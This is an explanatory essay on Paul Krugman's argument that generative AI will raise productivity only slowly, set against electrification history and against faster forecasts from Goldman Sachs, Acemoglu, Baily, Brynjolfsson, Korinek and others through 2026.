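# Paul Krugman against forecasts of a rapid generative-AI productivity boom

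## The March 2023 column and the history behind it

The American economist Paul Krugman won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2008 for his work on international trade and economic geography. He joined the New York Times as an opinion columnist in 2000 and now writes his own newsletter. On 31 March 2023, four months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, the Times published his column "A.I. May Change Everything, but Probably Not Too Quickly". The column was about generative AI, which refers to AI systems, such as large language models, that produce text, code or images on request.

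Krugman expected generative AI to make the economy more productive eventually, but he said nobody knew by how much, a question he returned to in October 2023 in *Will A.I. transform the economy, and if so, how?* He was fairly sure the gains would come slowly, as they had with electricity and computers, which each took decades to raise productivity. Other economists, some banks and AI developers expected large gains within years. The two sides were still arguing in late 2026, often over the same American statistics.

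### Productivity and its parts

Labor productivity is output per hour worked. It can rise because workers have more equipment, because they are better educated or more experienced, or because firms get more out of the labor and equipment they already have. Economists call growth in the capital available per hour worked "capital deepening". Output per combined unit of labor and capital is total factor productivity, or TFP, and its growth is the part that more inputs do not explain. An accounting identity ties these together:

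growth of labor productivity = growth of TFP + contribution of capital deepening + contribution of workforce quality

The contribution of capital deepening is the growth of capital per hour multiplied by capital's share of national income. If capital per hour grows by 3 percent in a year and capital earns a third of all income, capital deepening adds 1 percentage point to labor productivity growth. If a better workforce adds another 0.2 points and labor productivity grows by 2 percent, then TFP grows by 0.8 percent. Statisticians can't observe TFP directly and calculate it by this subtraction, so any error in measuring output or capital ends up in it.

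In 1987 the economist Robert Solow observed that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. This is known as the Solow paradox, and Krugman's column uses one well-known explanation for it.

### The column's argument

Krugman's column, reprinted in the Oman Observer as *AI may change everything, but probably not too quickly* (2023), begins with a few lines of bland forecasting that ChatGPT wrote at his request. He granted that the imitation of human writing was shocking, and that language models or their descendants would probably take over many tasks. He wrote that "nobody really knows" how large the effect will be, but he thought history offered some guidance on its timing.

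Intel introduced the microprocessor in 1971, and for half a century the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, as the company's co-founder Gordon Moore had predicted. Yet Taylor (2023), in *Nobel laureate Paul Krugman dampens expectations over A.I. like ChatGPT*, quotes Krugman as saying that America spent at least the first two decades of Moore's law in a productivity slowdown. Krugman says the boom came only in the 1990s, "and even then it was a bit disappointing".

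To explain the wait, Krugman turned to one of his favorite economics papers, "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), by the economic historian Paul David. David compared computers with the electrification of factories. Electric motors were widely available in the 1890s, but manufacturers first had to work out what to do with them, and the big gains came after the First World War. Offices later had a similar delay with computers, and Krugman noted that the two lags were about equally long. *A.I. May Change Everything, but Probably Not Too Quickly* (Carmona, 2023) describes the column's chart, in which productivity growth peaks around 1924 and again, at a lower level, around 2004.

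Krugman made the forecast in two sentences that don't quite match. In one, Krugman wrote that "ChatGPT and whatever follows are probably an economic story for the 2030s". The other, which Business Insider's *Don't expect ChatGPT to transform the US economy in the next decade* (2023) quotes in full, is about large language models "in their current form", which Krugman wrote should not affect economic projections for the next year and probably should not have a large effect on projections for the next decade. If a boom came early, Krugman could defend the second sentence by pointing out that the models had changed. That defense would not work for the first, because "whatever follows" includes every later model, so a large, clearly AI-driven gain in 2027 or 2028 would count against it.

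Marginal Revolution's *Paul Krugman on AI* highlights his remark that long-run growth prospects looked better than they had before computers could imitate people so well. He also criticized budget hawks, arguing that anyone who expects AI to accelerate growth radically should expect tax receipts to rise too, and so cannot consistently claim that the government must cut Medicare and Social Security to avoid a fiscal crisis.

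### What took the factories so long

The column's whole argument depends on David's account of electrification. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the engineering behind it. In a steam-powered mill, a single engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried power down to the machines, and other belts carried it through holes in the ceiling to the floors above. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts and belts turned from morning to night, however few machines were working, and when a shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped. Factories were cramped and multistorey because that was the efficient shape for a building powered by one engine in the basement.

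The first electric factories kept nearly all of this. Their owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, the motors stood in the basement near the engines they had replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through shafts and pulleys. Factories then adopted "group drive", in which each cluster of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. They could do without shafts altogether only with "unit drive", a separate motor for every machine.

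The large gains from electric motors came from rearranging the factory, although salesmen first sold the motors as a way to save energy. Fuel for power made up between 0.5 and 3 percent of production costs, Devine reports, and group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, a saving of less than 1 percent of total cost. Without overhead shafts, a manufacturer could place machines in the order of the work, run cranes anywhere in the building, let in light, and add a wing without rehanging anything. F. B. Crocker, a Columbia professor who collected manufacturers' reports, said in 1901 that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workers.

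Engineers knew about the gains by 1901, almost twenty years before the national boom. Several things delayed the boom. Unit drive often needed five to seven times the motor capacity of group drive. Toolmakers still designed most machines for belts and pulleys. Cheap power from utilities was slow to arrive, and in 1909 factories themselves generated the electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the delay mainly to the old buildings, which still worked and were unprofitable to scrap. Many firms switched to unit drive only in the 1920s, when the investment climate gave them a reason to build new, single-story plants.

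The table sets Devine's figures for electric power beside the growth of labor productivity in manufacturing, worked out from the index he reprints.

| Year | Electric share of power for driving machinery | Growth of output per hour, previous ten years (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 1.4% |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 1.3% |
| 1919 | 53% | 1.1% |
| 1929 | 78% | 5.6% |

By 1919 more than half of factory power was electric, but productivity growth had, if anything, slipped. It then quintupled in the 1920s. David and Wright, who fit a trend line instead of joining end points, put it at 5.1 percent a year for the decade. Very little of the jump came from capital deepening, since output rose by 64 percent over the decade while capital input rose by 8 percent and hours fell by 5 percent. David and Wright estimate that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by more than 5 percent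 a year, after about three decades at less than 1 percent. The speedup was also broad, occurring in thirteen of fourteen industry groups.

David applied this history to computers by comparing stages of adoption. David and Wright reckon that by the late 1980s computers had spread through the American economy about as far as electricity had spread through its factories by the start of the century. On that reading, Solow made his remark when nobody should yet have expected much effect on productivity.

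National averages can hide what happened at the firms that adopted electricity first. In *Gains from factory electrification*, Damron (2025) used records of individual North Carolina factories from 1905 to 1926 and followed the same textile mills over time to separate the effect of electricity from existing differences between mills. Mills that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those that did not. Many manufacturers still kept older power sources, and Damron examines finance and infrastructure as possible reasons. The lag therefore seems to be largely one of diffusion, meaning the spread of a technology through firms and the reorganization needed to use it well. Those who expect AI to be quicker can point out that a mill needed a power line and often a new building, while an office can reach a language model over its existing internet connection. But the office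 still has to reorganize its work, which was the other half of David's explanation.

### Two complications

Krugman did not pretend that the history was tidy. He raised two puzzles himself.

First, the computer boom lasted only about a decade, from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, before productivity growth fell back. A technology's boost to productivity growth can therefore come late and still be brief, and David's account doesn't explain why.

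The second is the boom after the Second World War. From the 1940s to around 1970 American productivity grew at least as fast as it did in the computer years, for a whole generation, without any radically new technology to drive it. Krugman cited the management writer Peter Drucker, whose 1969 book *The Age of Discontinuity* implied by its title that the preceding decades had been an age of continuity. The country got vastly richer on things like the internal combustion engine, which had been around for decades. Krugman concluded that people should be even more skeptical about predicting growth from recent inventions. (He still thought so in June 2026, when Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, called electrification "a good choice" of example but wanted equal weight for these two episodes.)

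The postwar boom can be read in more than one way. If the gasoline engine was still raising productivity in 1960, the boom looks like a third case of a long lag, which strengthens the column's thesis. But if growth depends so loosely on recent inventions, the invention of ChatGPT is a poor guide to growth in the 2030s as well as the 2020s, so Krugman's skepticism also applies to his own later date.

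### Where the 2030s come from

Electric motors became widely available in the 1890s and raised productivity in the 1920s, about 30 years later. The microprocessor dates from 1971, and the computer boom began around 1995, about 24 years later. If generative AI followed the same lags, counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, its boom would arrive around 2046 based on the microprocessor or 2052 based on the electric motor.

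Krugman expected the effects in the 2030s, 8 to 17 years after ChatGPT's release. His forecast sounded pessimistic in the spring of 2023, but it implies that generative AI will spread much faster than either precedent, perhaps three times as fast if the effects arrive in 2030. The history supports "later than you think", but it doesn't show that the effects will come in the 2030s.

The arithmetic depends on the start dates, which are matters of judgment. It could be made to work by counting from 2012, when neural networks made their breakthrough in image recognition, because 24 years from then is 2036. But the earlier technologies would then need earlier start dates too. Factories first used electric motors in 1883, by Devine's account, and businesses were buying mainframe computers in the 1950s, so those lags would grow to something like 35 and 40 years. Shifting the start dates by a decade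 changes the answer by about as much as the two sides disagree.

Two cases would be thin evidence even with firm dates, and economists picked these two because the payoff did come eventually and was large enough to notice. David and Wright also insist that the electric motor alone does not account for the productivity gains of the 1920s. Immigration from Europe, more than a million people a year in the decade before 1914, stopped with the war, and Congress then shut it off by law. Industrial wages rose 50 to 70 percent relative to prices within a decade, which pushed employers to get more out of each worker. High schools were producing people who could learn a succession of routines, and state regulation had made it easier to build large regional power networks.

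Britain is a useful comparison because it adopted the same technology without all of the same help. Its manufacturing TFP growth rose from 0.6 percent a year before 1914 to 1.9 percent between 1924 and 1937, a real acceleration but much smaller than the American one. Britain also caught up quickly, building most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933. By the end of the decade its factories were about as electrified as American ones. David and Wright think that a latecomer can avoid the leader's mistakes. Both the size of the productivity gain and the time it took to arrive depended on more than the electric motor itself.

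David himself was wary of such forecasts. Krugman wrote that the computer payoff arrived as David had "in effect, predicted". But in 1999, with that boom under way, David and Wright made a weaker claim. They said the comparison with electricity showed that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, not that a surge had to come, let alone when. They did see signs that faster growth might be coming, but they thought resemblances between the two statistical records were "more likely than not to be mere matters of coincidence". Krugman's observation that the two lags were similar in length is one such resemblance.

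The part of the argument that still holds is that firms have to reorganize before a general-purpose technology (one used across most of the economy that prompts further inventions) shows up in national productivity, and reorganizing takes time. This is a good reason to doubt a boom within two or three years, but a much weaker reason to doubt one within eight.

### The fax machine

Critics replied that Krugman had underestimated a new technology before. In *Why most economists' predictions are wrong*, written for the technology magazine The Red Herring, Krugman (1998) predicted that the growth of the internet would slow drastically because "most people have nothing to say to each other". He added that by 2005 or so, it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. People have quoted these predictions against him ever since. He told Snopes, a fact-checking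 site, that he had been trying to be provocative and "got it wrong".

The economics writer Noah Smith cited the line again in October 2026, while disputing Krugman's newer claim that AI does nothing for most Americans. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, suspects that Krugman has a "blind spot" about the value of new technologies. He points out that America was already well into a productivity boom when Krugman wrote the 1998 piece, and that the internet was part of that boom because companies used it to rearrange supply chains and to find customers, suppliers and workers more cheaply.

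Krugman had already answered the charge in April 2023, days after the AI column, in "The Internet Was an Economic Disappointment". He conceded that he had been wrong about the internet petering out, but defended his prediction about the economy. He argued that a fundamental innovation should cause sustained growth in both labor productivity and TFP. He looked at growth over 25-year spans in official figures going back to 1948 and found no great boom after the rise of the internet. He answered the objection that official statistics miss free pleasures such as streamed concerts by saying that they had always missed some benefits, including the fall in infant mortality. He asked whether broadband was really a bigger change than the washing machine, which about one in five American households had around 1920 and almost everyone could use by 1970. He added that most of what people consume is still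 physical goods and in-person services.

Krugman has had some support on this. BloombergQuint's *Paul Krugman Got Something Very Right About the Internet* gives the first half of the prediction a zero but calls the second "completely defensible". Smith argues that whether the internet disappointed depends on what one expected of it, and he cites research that found large gains to households from online shopping and good home connections.

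A 25-year average is a hard test for a ten-year boom because it includes the weak years that followed. It can show that the internet did not lift growth for a generation, which is what Krugman wanted to know, but it doesn't vindicate his 1998 forecast of what was coming next, which was plainly wrong. The same article predicted that "Productivity will drop sharply this year", a claim that gets much less attention than the one about the fax machine. Krugman wrote that the strong figures for 1997 would prove to be a blip and that the pundits who thought a technology-led boom had begun were mistaken. The boom had begun, and productivity growth did not fall, as Econlib (2010) noted when reviewing the list. In an interview quoted by Econlib (2014), Krugman said that he had "greatly underestimated the economic impact of IT".

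This miss is the more damaging one for the argument about AI, because it concerned timing, the part of the 2023 forecast that Krugman was surest of, and because he made it when he already had early evidence of a boom. It does not weaken the electrification history, which rests on other people's research. David's paper had been in print for eight years by 1998, and a reader who took it seriously would have hesitated to dismiss a good year for productivity a quarter of a century after the microprocessor arrived. Krugman argued instead that information technology employed no more than 3 or 4 percent of American workers, too few for progress there to have much effect on the whole economy. By 2023 he had dropped that argument for David's, which is better. But his record is a reason for caution about his ability, or anyone's, to tell from a year or two of figures whether a boom has started.

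## The faster forecasts and Krugman's answer in October 2023

Krugman's March column gave no figure for how much generative AI would add to the economy. Five days earlier, Goldman Sachs had published *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, in which Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues estimated that widespread use of generative AI could raise American labor productivity growth by almost 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years. That would roughly double the recent growth rate of about 1.5 percent a year.

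### How Goldman Sachs reached 1.5 points

The bank's economists started from O*NET, a database that breaks more than 900 American occupations into tasks. They judged that AI could handle 13 of its 39 kinds of work activity, including processing information and scheduling. O*NET also rates the difficulty of tasks from 1 to 7, and they assumed that AI could manage anything up to a 4, such as working out the interest cost of financing a new building. They ruled out jobs done mostly outdoors or by hand. On these assumptions, AI could do a quarter of all American work. The share was 46 percent in office support, 44 percent in law and 6 percent in construction.

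They then assumed that AI would replace a worker if it could do at least half of the job, which meant replacing 7 percent of workers. Another 63 percent would keep their jobs and get more done, and AI would barely affect the other 30 percent. The 1.5 points combine the labor that firms save, the extra output of people who keep their jobs, and an adjustment for displaced workers, most of whom would find new, slightly less productive work.

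Most of the gain comes from the people who keep their jobs. If AI displaced nobody, the boost would still be 1.2 points. This part of the forecast relies on five studies of firms that had adopted older kinds of AI. After adoption, output per worker grew faster by a median of 2.6 points a year. Hatzius and colleagues admit that such results are hard to extrapolate to generative AI. Early adopters may also be the firms with the most to gain, in which case the national effect would be smaller.

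The estimated boost ranges from 0.3 points a year, if AI could do nothing harder than skim a short article for its main point, to 2.9 points, if it could analyze the cost of medical care at every American hospital. Spreading the same gains over twenty years would halve the annual figure.

The ten years also begin only when about half of businesses have adopted generative AI, not in 2023. The bank based that condition on the electric motor and the personal computer, nearly the same precedents Krugman used, and noted that both productivity booms had started about twenty years after the breakthrough.

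### A higher level and faster growth

In May 2023, *Machines of mind* (Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2023) presented a second version of the case for a boom. It called Goldman's estimate reasonable and described two ways AI could raise output.

The first is a one-time rise in the level of output. Hulten's theorem holds that a productivity gain in one part of a competitive economy raises national productivity by the gain multiplied by that part's share of the economy. If AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive over a decade or two, and cognitive work accounts for 60 percent of value added, national productivity rises by 0.30 × 0.60, or 18 percent. Growth returns to its old rate once the technology has spread everywhere.

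The second effect is on the growth rate itself, because cognitive workers also do research and bring new methods into firms. If productivity has been growing by 2 percent a year and AI makes the people behind that growth 20 percent more productive, productivity growth rises to 2.4 percent a year. The difference would be hard to notice in a single year, but after ten years the economy would be about 4 percent larger than without AI's effect on growth (Baily and colleagues say 5), and the gap would keep widening.

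They also sketched a twenty-year path on which the two effects together nearly double output. That path adds a full percentage point to growth, but the worked example supports only 0.4 points. Under the same formula, researchers and managers would have to become two-thirds more productive to raise growth from the baseline of 1.5 percent to 2.5 percent. They offer no evidence for a gain of that size, so the doubling is better read as an illustration of compounding than as a forecast.

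### Why AI might spread faster than electricity

Baily and colleagues accepted much of Krugman's history. Brynjolfsson had helped develop the "productivity J-curve", the claim that measured productivity first lags and later jumps because statisticians don't count early spending on reorganization as investment. But the three economists thought generative AI could raise productivity sooner than earlier technologies had, because it reaches users as software over the existing internet. ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months, and none of them had to buy equipment. Microsoft and Google were adding the technology to office programs that much of the cognitive workforce already used, and people could give it instructions in ordinary language.

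The faster forecasts were right about how quickly people would take up generative AI. Wells (2026) reports in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* that businesses have adopted AI faster than they adopted personal computers or the internet at comparable stages. But he also describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, in which just under 70 percent of firms used AI and 89 percent reported no effect on productivity. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that adoption was growing rapidly, while most firms used AI lightly or not at all.

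These firms resemble the mills that bought an electric motor but kept their old shafts and belts. Generative AI has clearly entered firms faster than electricity did, but the evidence that firms are reorganizing their work faster is much weaker.

### Ten percent a year and more

Even the optimistic economists of 2023 described growth only a percentage point or two faster. Some people who build AI expect far more. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, said in February 2026 that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. The essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote of 30 percent a year and beyond, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advised people to allow for doublings of the economy in the 2030s. Moll and Imas (2026) collect these examples in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*

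Small differences in growth rates compound into enormous differences in wealth. After fifteen years, a country growing at 4.7 percent a year is twice as rich, while one growing at 16.6 percent is ten times as rich, and a hundred times as rich after thirty.

Growth theory does permit such rates. Normally each extra machine adds less than the last, because there are only so many workers to run them. If machines can do the workers' jobs too, output rises in proportion to capital. In the simplest textbook version, output is *A* × *K*, where *K* is the stock of capital and *A* is what a unit of capital produces in a year. If the economy invests a share *s* of its output and a share *d* of its capital wears out each year, then

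growth rate = *s* × *A* − *d*

Even with every job automated, an economy that invests 25 percent of output, loses 5 percent of its capital a year and gets 33 cents of output from each dollar of capital grows by about 3 percent a year. To grow by 15 percent, it would have to get 80 cents from each dollar. Growth that fast therefore requires very rapid improvement in technology as well as full automation. This is why the fastest forecasts depend on AI that does research, including research on AI.

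Moll and Imas list automated research as one of five conditions that must all hold. Automation also has to spread quickly through the whole economy. People have to keep spending on what machines make. If those goods become cheap and buyers turn to whatever still needs human labor or scarce materials, that slower part of the economy limits overall growth. Somebody has to buy the output, and firms have to invest to produce it. Finally, AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the economic gains.

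Moll and Imas think double-digit growth in the next 10 to 15 years is extremely unlikely. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline and point out that even this would be massive. They have also bet that American growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. They do not doubt the technology. AI systems were solving long-open problems in mathematics by late 2026, and Moll and Imas cite OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution, a result about the equations of fluid flow, as a sign that the explosion in capabilities is "already happening".

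Anton Korinek, one of the three economists who wrote *Machines of mind*, has since helped build a growth model whose extreme scenario reaches the range Amodei gave in an interview. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the Anthropic Institute, part of Amodei's company, presents three scenarios to 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by that year. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then and growth reaches 15 percent a year, but workers' share of national income falls from 60 to 45 percent and almost a fifth of cognitive workers are looking for a job.

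### Acemoglu's multiplication

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in 2024. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) he used the same theorem as *Machines of mind*. The gain in TFP is the share of tasks that AI affects, multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out his inputs:

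- AI could do tasks that make up 20 percent of GDP, and firms will find it profitable to automate 23 percent of these within ten years. 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6 percent of the economy.
- Where firms use AI, it cuts labor costs by 27 percent, and labor makes up 53.5 percent of the cost. 0.27 × 0.535 = a total saving of 14.4 percent.
- 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.66 percent.

That is the gain for the whole decade, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu then lowered it to roughly 0.55 percent, because the cost saving came from only two experiments, both of which tested easy, well-defined tasks. In one, people with access to ChatGPT finished writing tasks 40 percent faster, and in the other, AI made call-center workers 14 percent more productive, for an average of 27 percent.

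*Machines of mind* used the same theorem to estimate 18 percent, about 27 times the other estimate. Larger savings on each task account for a factor of about two. The rest comes from the share of the economy's work that AI changes, which is 60 percent in *Machines of mind* and 4.6 percent in the other calculation. Much of that gap reflects a disagreement about how AI will spread, the subject of Krugman's March column.

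The French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put their own inputs into Acemoglu's formula in 2024 and got a result ten times as large as his. The table adds the three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues. They measure savings in logarithms, so their 0.80 means that costs fall by 55 percent.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek, modest | Korinek, substantial | Korinek, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
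| Share of work AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work where firms use it | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Saving where they do | 27% | 40% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Labor's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| TFP gain | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.7% in 6 years | 3.1% in 6 years | 13.4% in 6 years |

Most of the tenfold gap between the low and high results comes from multiplying the differences in three assumptions. Compared with Acemoglu, Aghion and Bunel assume that 3 times as much work is exposed to AI, that firms will automate 2.2 times as large a share of that work, and that the savings will be 1.5 times as large. Their figures for labor's share hardly differ from his.

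Acemoglu's critics object most to what he left out. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* says he dismissed AI's effect on research and development in a single sentence, although even a mild change there could double productivity growth. His formula does cover only the first of the two effects in *Machines of mind*. Over ten years, the omission matters less than it might seem if research speeds up by a fifth, as in the worked example, but it matters enormously if AI automates research outright. His estimates of cost savings are also out of date, because both experiments behind them used models far weaker than those on sale in 2026.

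In June 2026 Acemoglu still expected a total factor productivity gain of about 0.55 percent over a decade, with firms profitably automating about 5 percent of tasks, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*. He puts the effect on GDP at 1 to 1.5 percent. He said huge gains from automation would need something close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly any kind of cognitive work as well as people can. In April he told an audience that widespread automation would not come in the next few years, according to Hemmadi (2026), in *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects*. In October he granted that current models have "impressive capabilities", in posts that Gans (2026) collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*. But he suspects that the laboratories are producing a "distorted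 intelligence" that will malfunction more as people demand more from it.

### The October column

Krugman returned to the subject on 3 October 2023, when interest in ChatGPT seemed to be fading. He called generative AI "souped-up autocorrect", a phrase he had heard from others, but argued that this hardly limited its importance, because much of what skilled workers do is arguably souped-up autocorrect too.

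To estimate the size of the boom, Krugman used Goldman's forecast, which he rounded to a total productivity gain of about 15 percent over a decade. "Is this plausible? Actually, yes", he wrote, citing the computer boom of 1995 to 2005. He plotted productivity on a logarithmic scale, where steady growth makes a straight line, and extended the trend line from 1973 to 1995. By the time the boom tapered off, productivity was about 12 percent above that line, and he thought AI was arguably a more profound innovation than the technologies behind that boom.

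This can be consistent with his April 2023 article, even though that article called the internet an economic disappointment. A 12 percent gain spread over the 25-year spans he used there is less than half a percentage point a year. A 15 percent gain from AI over a similar span would also be a disappointment by that standard.

The comparison also depends on the guess that AI matters more than computers did. Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies technology and work, guesses the opposite in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026). He writes that the country would be fortunate if AI matched even the short-lived computer boom, because AI automates a fundamentally different kind of work from the personal computer and the internet.

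Krugman did not expect mass unemployment. He noted that spreadsheets had eliminated many bookkeeping jobs while employment in financial analysis grew. He thought the losers would mostly be well-paid administrative workers, so AI would more likely than not reduce income inequality.

He then turned to federal debt. In March he had said only that faster growth would bring in more tax. Now he added a point about interest. The ratio of debt to GDP changes each year by roughly

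(interest rate − growth rate) × debt ratio + new borrowing for everything except interest

with both rates adjusted for inflation. For years the interest rate had been below the growth rate, so the existing debt tended to melt away relative to GDP. By late 2023 real interest rates had risen above the 1.8 percent that the Federal Reserve and others expected for long-run growth. Suppose that debt equals one year's GDP and the interest rate is 2.2 percent. At 1.8 percent growth, interest pushes the ratio up by 0.4 points a year. Add Goldman's 1.5 points to growth and the ratio falls by 1.1 points a year instead. Krugman concluded that if the optimists were at all right, debt would not be a big concern after all.

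He did not mention that an AI boom could also raise interest rates, as firms borrow to invest and people who expect to be richer save less. Higher rates would shrink the improvement and might eliminate it.

### Whether October fits March

In March, Krugman had written that language models in their current form probably should not change projections for the next decade very much. Whether a 15 percent gain over a decade contradicts this depends on when the decade starts. If the extra 1.5 points a year had begun in late 2023, productivity in 2033 would be 16 percent higher than without AI, and projections that followed his March advice would have been far too low. If the extra growth begins in 2030, productivity in 2033 would be less than 5 percent higher, and most of the gain would come later.

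Goldman's economists meant the later kind of decade, one that starts only after half of businesses have adopted the technology. They were also uncertain enough to leave the estimate out of the bank's baseline forecasts, as Krugman recommended five days later. They gave dates in Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, where they expected a measurable effect on American GDP from 2027 and a boost to growth of only 0.4 percentage points by 2034, which is close to "an economic story for the 2030s".

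The size of the productivity boom that Krugman accepted in October is compatible with the delay he predicted in March, but his argument about debt is not. He wrote that if the optimists were right, growth would be much higher than 1.8 percent "over the next decade", which drops Goldman's condition about adoption and starts the boom at once. Because that claim was conditional and he never withdrew his forecast of delay, he probably hadn't changed his mind. But if the gains arrive in the 2030s, they can't help with the debt for most of the 2020s.

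### The forecasters in 2026

Goldman's Joseph Briggs stayed optimistic but put more emphasis on how long the gains would take. In 2024, in Goldman Sachs' *AI is showing very positive signs of boosting GDP*, he said he expected a smaller impact on productivity until firms used AI more in regular work. That summer Goldman Sachs (2024) published his view alongside those of Acemoglu and the bank's own Jim Covello, who argued that the technology could not solve the complex problems that would justify more than $1 trillion of planned spending. Erik Brynjolfsson, by contrast, thinks the payoff may already be starting.

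Martin Baily, the third economist behind *Machines of mind*, still expects a noteworthy rise in productivity but doesn't put a number on it. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026), Baily, Byrne and colleagues ask whether generative AI is the kind of invention that raises growth for a long time. They find signs that it is a general-purpose technology. It is spreading, other inventions such as coding agents build on it, and it keeps getting cheaper. The cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024. They also think it may be an "invention in the method of invention", one that makes research more efficient, as the microscope did.

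Their adoption figures help show whether half of businesses were using AI, the point at which Goldman expected the boom to start. The Census Bureau found about 17 percent of American firms using AI in March 2026, while the consultancy McKinsey reported 88 percent in November 2025. The Census sample is representative and consists almost entirely of smaller firms, while McKinsey's leans heavily toward large corporations. The Census share is far below half, but it understates how much work AI could already affect, because large firms employ so many people. A Gallup survey from late 2025 found that half of workers had used AI on the job and 13 percent used it daily.

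Baily and colleagues give several reasons why the gains could be late or small. Companies that were digital from the start can adopt AI easily, but others have to reorganize first, and how quickly they do so will largely determine the size and timing of the effect. The transistor and the basics of computer design existed by the end of the 1940s, but the productivity surge came some fifty years later. Investors may have built too many data centers. AI may also be less useful in science than it looks, if models rely on rules of thumb without learning the underlying laws.

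Their last reason is that earlier digital technologies, including older forms of machine learning, already contribute to measured productivity growth, and that contribution may be fading. If it is, generative AI would have to make up for the decline before productivity growth could rise. It could therefore add a great deal compared with an economy without it and still leave the national growth rate about where it was.

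## Krugman's arguments in 2025 and 2026

Krugman left the New York Times at the end of 2024 and now publishes on the newsletter platform Substack, where he often writes and talks about AI. He remained uncertain about the subject. In *Talking With Paul Kedrosky* (December 2025), he told Kedrosky, an investor, that AI left him "completely at sea". Three months later, in *The Economics of Technological Change* (2026), he wrote that he had "no special insights" into what it would do. But his reasons for doubting a quick boom changed. By the fall of 2026 he was writing less about how long the gains would take and more about what the investment was costing everyone else.

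### Adopting AI before it has proved useful

In June 2025 Krugman recorded a conversation with Martin Wolf, the chief economics commentator of the Financial Times, published as *Talking AI With Martin Wolf*. Wolf described the history of electrification and asked whether AI might also have larger effects than people think but take longer to produce them. "In principle, that should be my view", Krugman answered. But his impression was that firms were rushing to install AI because it was fashionable, before anyone had proved it useful. He complained that AI had made search engines worse and that turning it off took extra work. He also doubted Amazon's announcement that AI would let it shed many workers, since most of its roughly 1.1 million employees move goods around warehouses.

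Under both explanations, widespread AI use would bring little productivity growth in the first few years. In Paul David's account of electrification, the technology works, but the gains come late because firms are slow to reorganize around it. In the account Krugman gave Wolf, firms follow a fashion and adopt AI too fast, and there may never be a gain. A rising share of firms using AI is therefore weak evidence of future gains unless David's account applies.

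Results from the most advanced users should help show whether AI resembles electric motors or is mostly a fashion. Some factories gained a lot from electric motors long before national productivity figures rose. If AI follows the same pattern, firms that have reorganized around it should already have large gains. Krugman gave Wolf impressions of the mid-2025 models, not evidence of this kind. His 2023 forecast also depended on David's account. If AI is mostly a fashion, there is no particular reason to expect a boom in the 2030s or any other decade.

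### The argument over interest rates

By early 2026, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, Federal Reserve board member Stephen Miran, and Kevin Warsh, President Trump's choice to lead the Federal Reserve (the Fed, America's central bank), were arguing that the coming AI boom allowed the Fed to cut interest rates immediately. They argued that AI would raise productivity sharply, which would lower production costs and so bring down inflation.

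In *No, AI Doesn't Justify Lower Interest Rates* (2026), Krugman granted that cheaper production holds down inflation, other things equal. But he argued that nobody yet knew whether the productivity gains would come, and that the AI boom was meanwhile pushing prices up. Data centers were raising electricity prices, and their demand for memory chips had roughly tripled the price of those chips.

He also warned that a technology can change daily life without showing up in the productivity figures. Apple introduced the iPhone in 2007, and Krugman finds the economic benefit of the mobile internet "invisible in the data". The productivity boom that began around 1995 owed a lot to dull improvements such as better inventory management at Walmart. The smartphone is an imperfect precedent for AI, because people bought it largely for themselves, while firms buy AI to do work. Slow growth after 2007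 also does not prove that smartphones added nothing, since growth might have been slower without them.

Krugman's other objection applies even if the optimists are right about productivity. A technology boom makes firms invest heavily, which can overheat the economy before the new equipment has produced much. In the 1990s interest rates had to stay fairly high to prevent this. Krugman says that Alan Greenspan, who ran the Fed at the time, cut rates during that boom only in a financial emergency, and otherwise merely refrained from raising them when unemployment got very low. This slightly oversimplifies the record, since the Fed lowered its rate by three-quarters of a point between July 1995 and January 1996, as the boom was starting.

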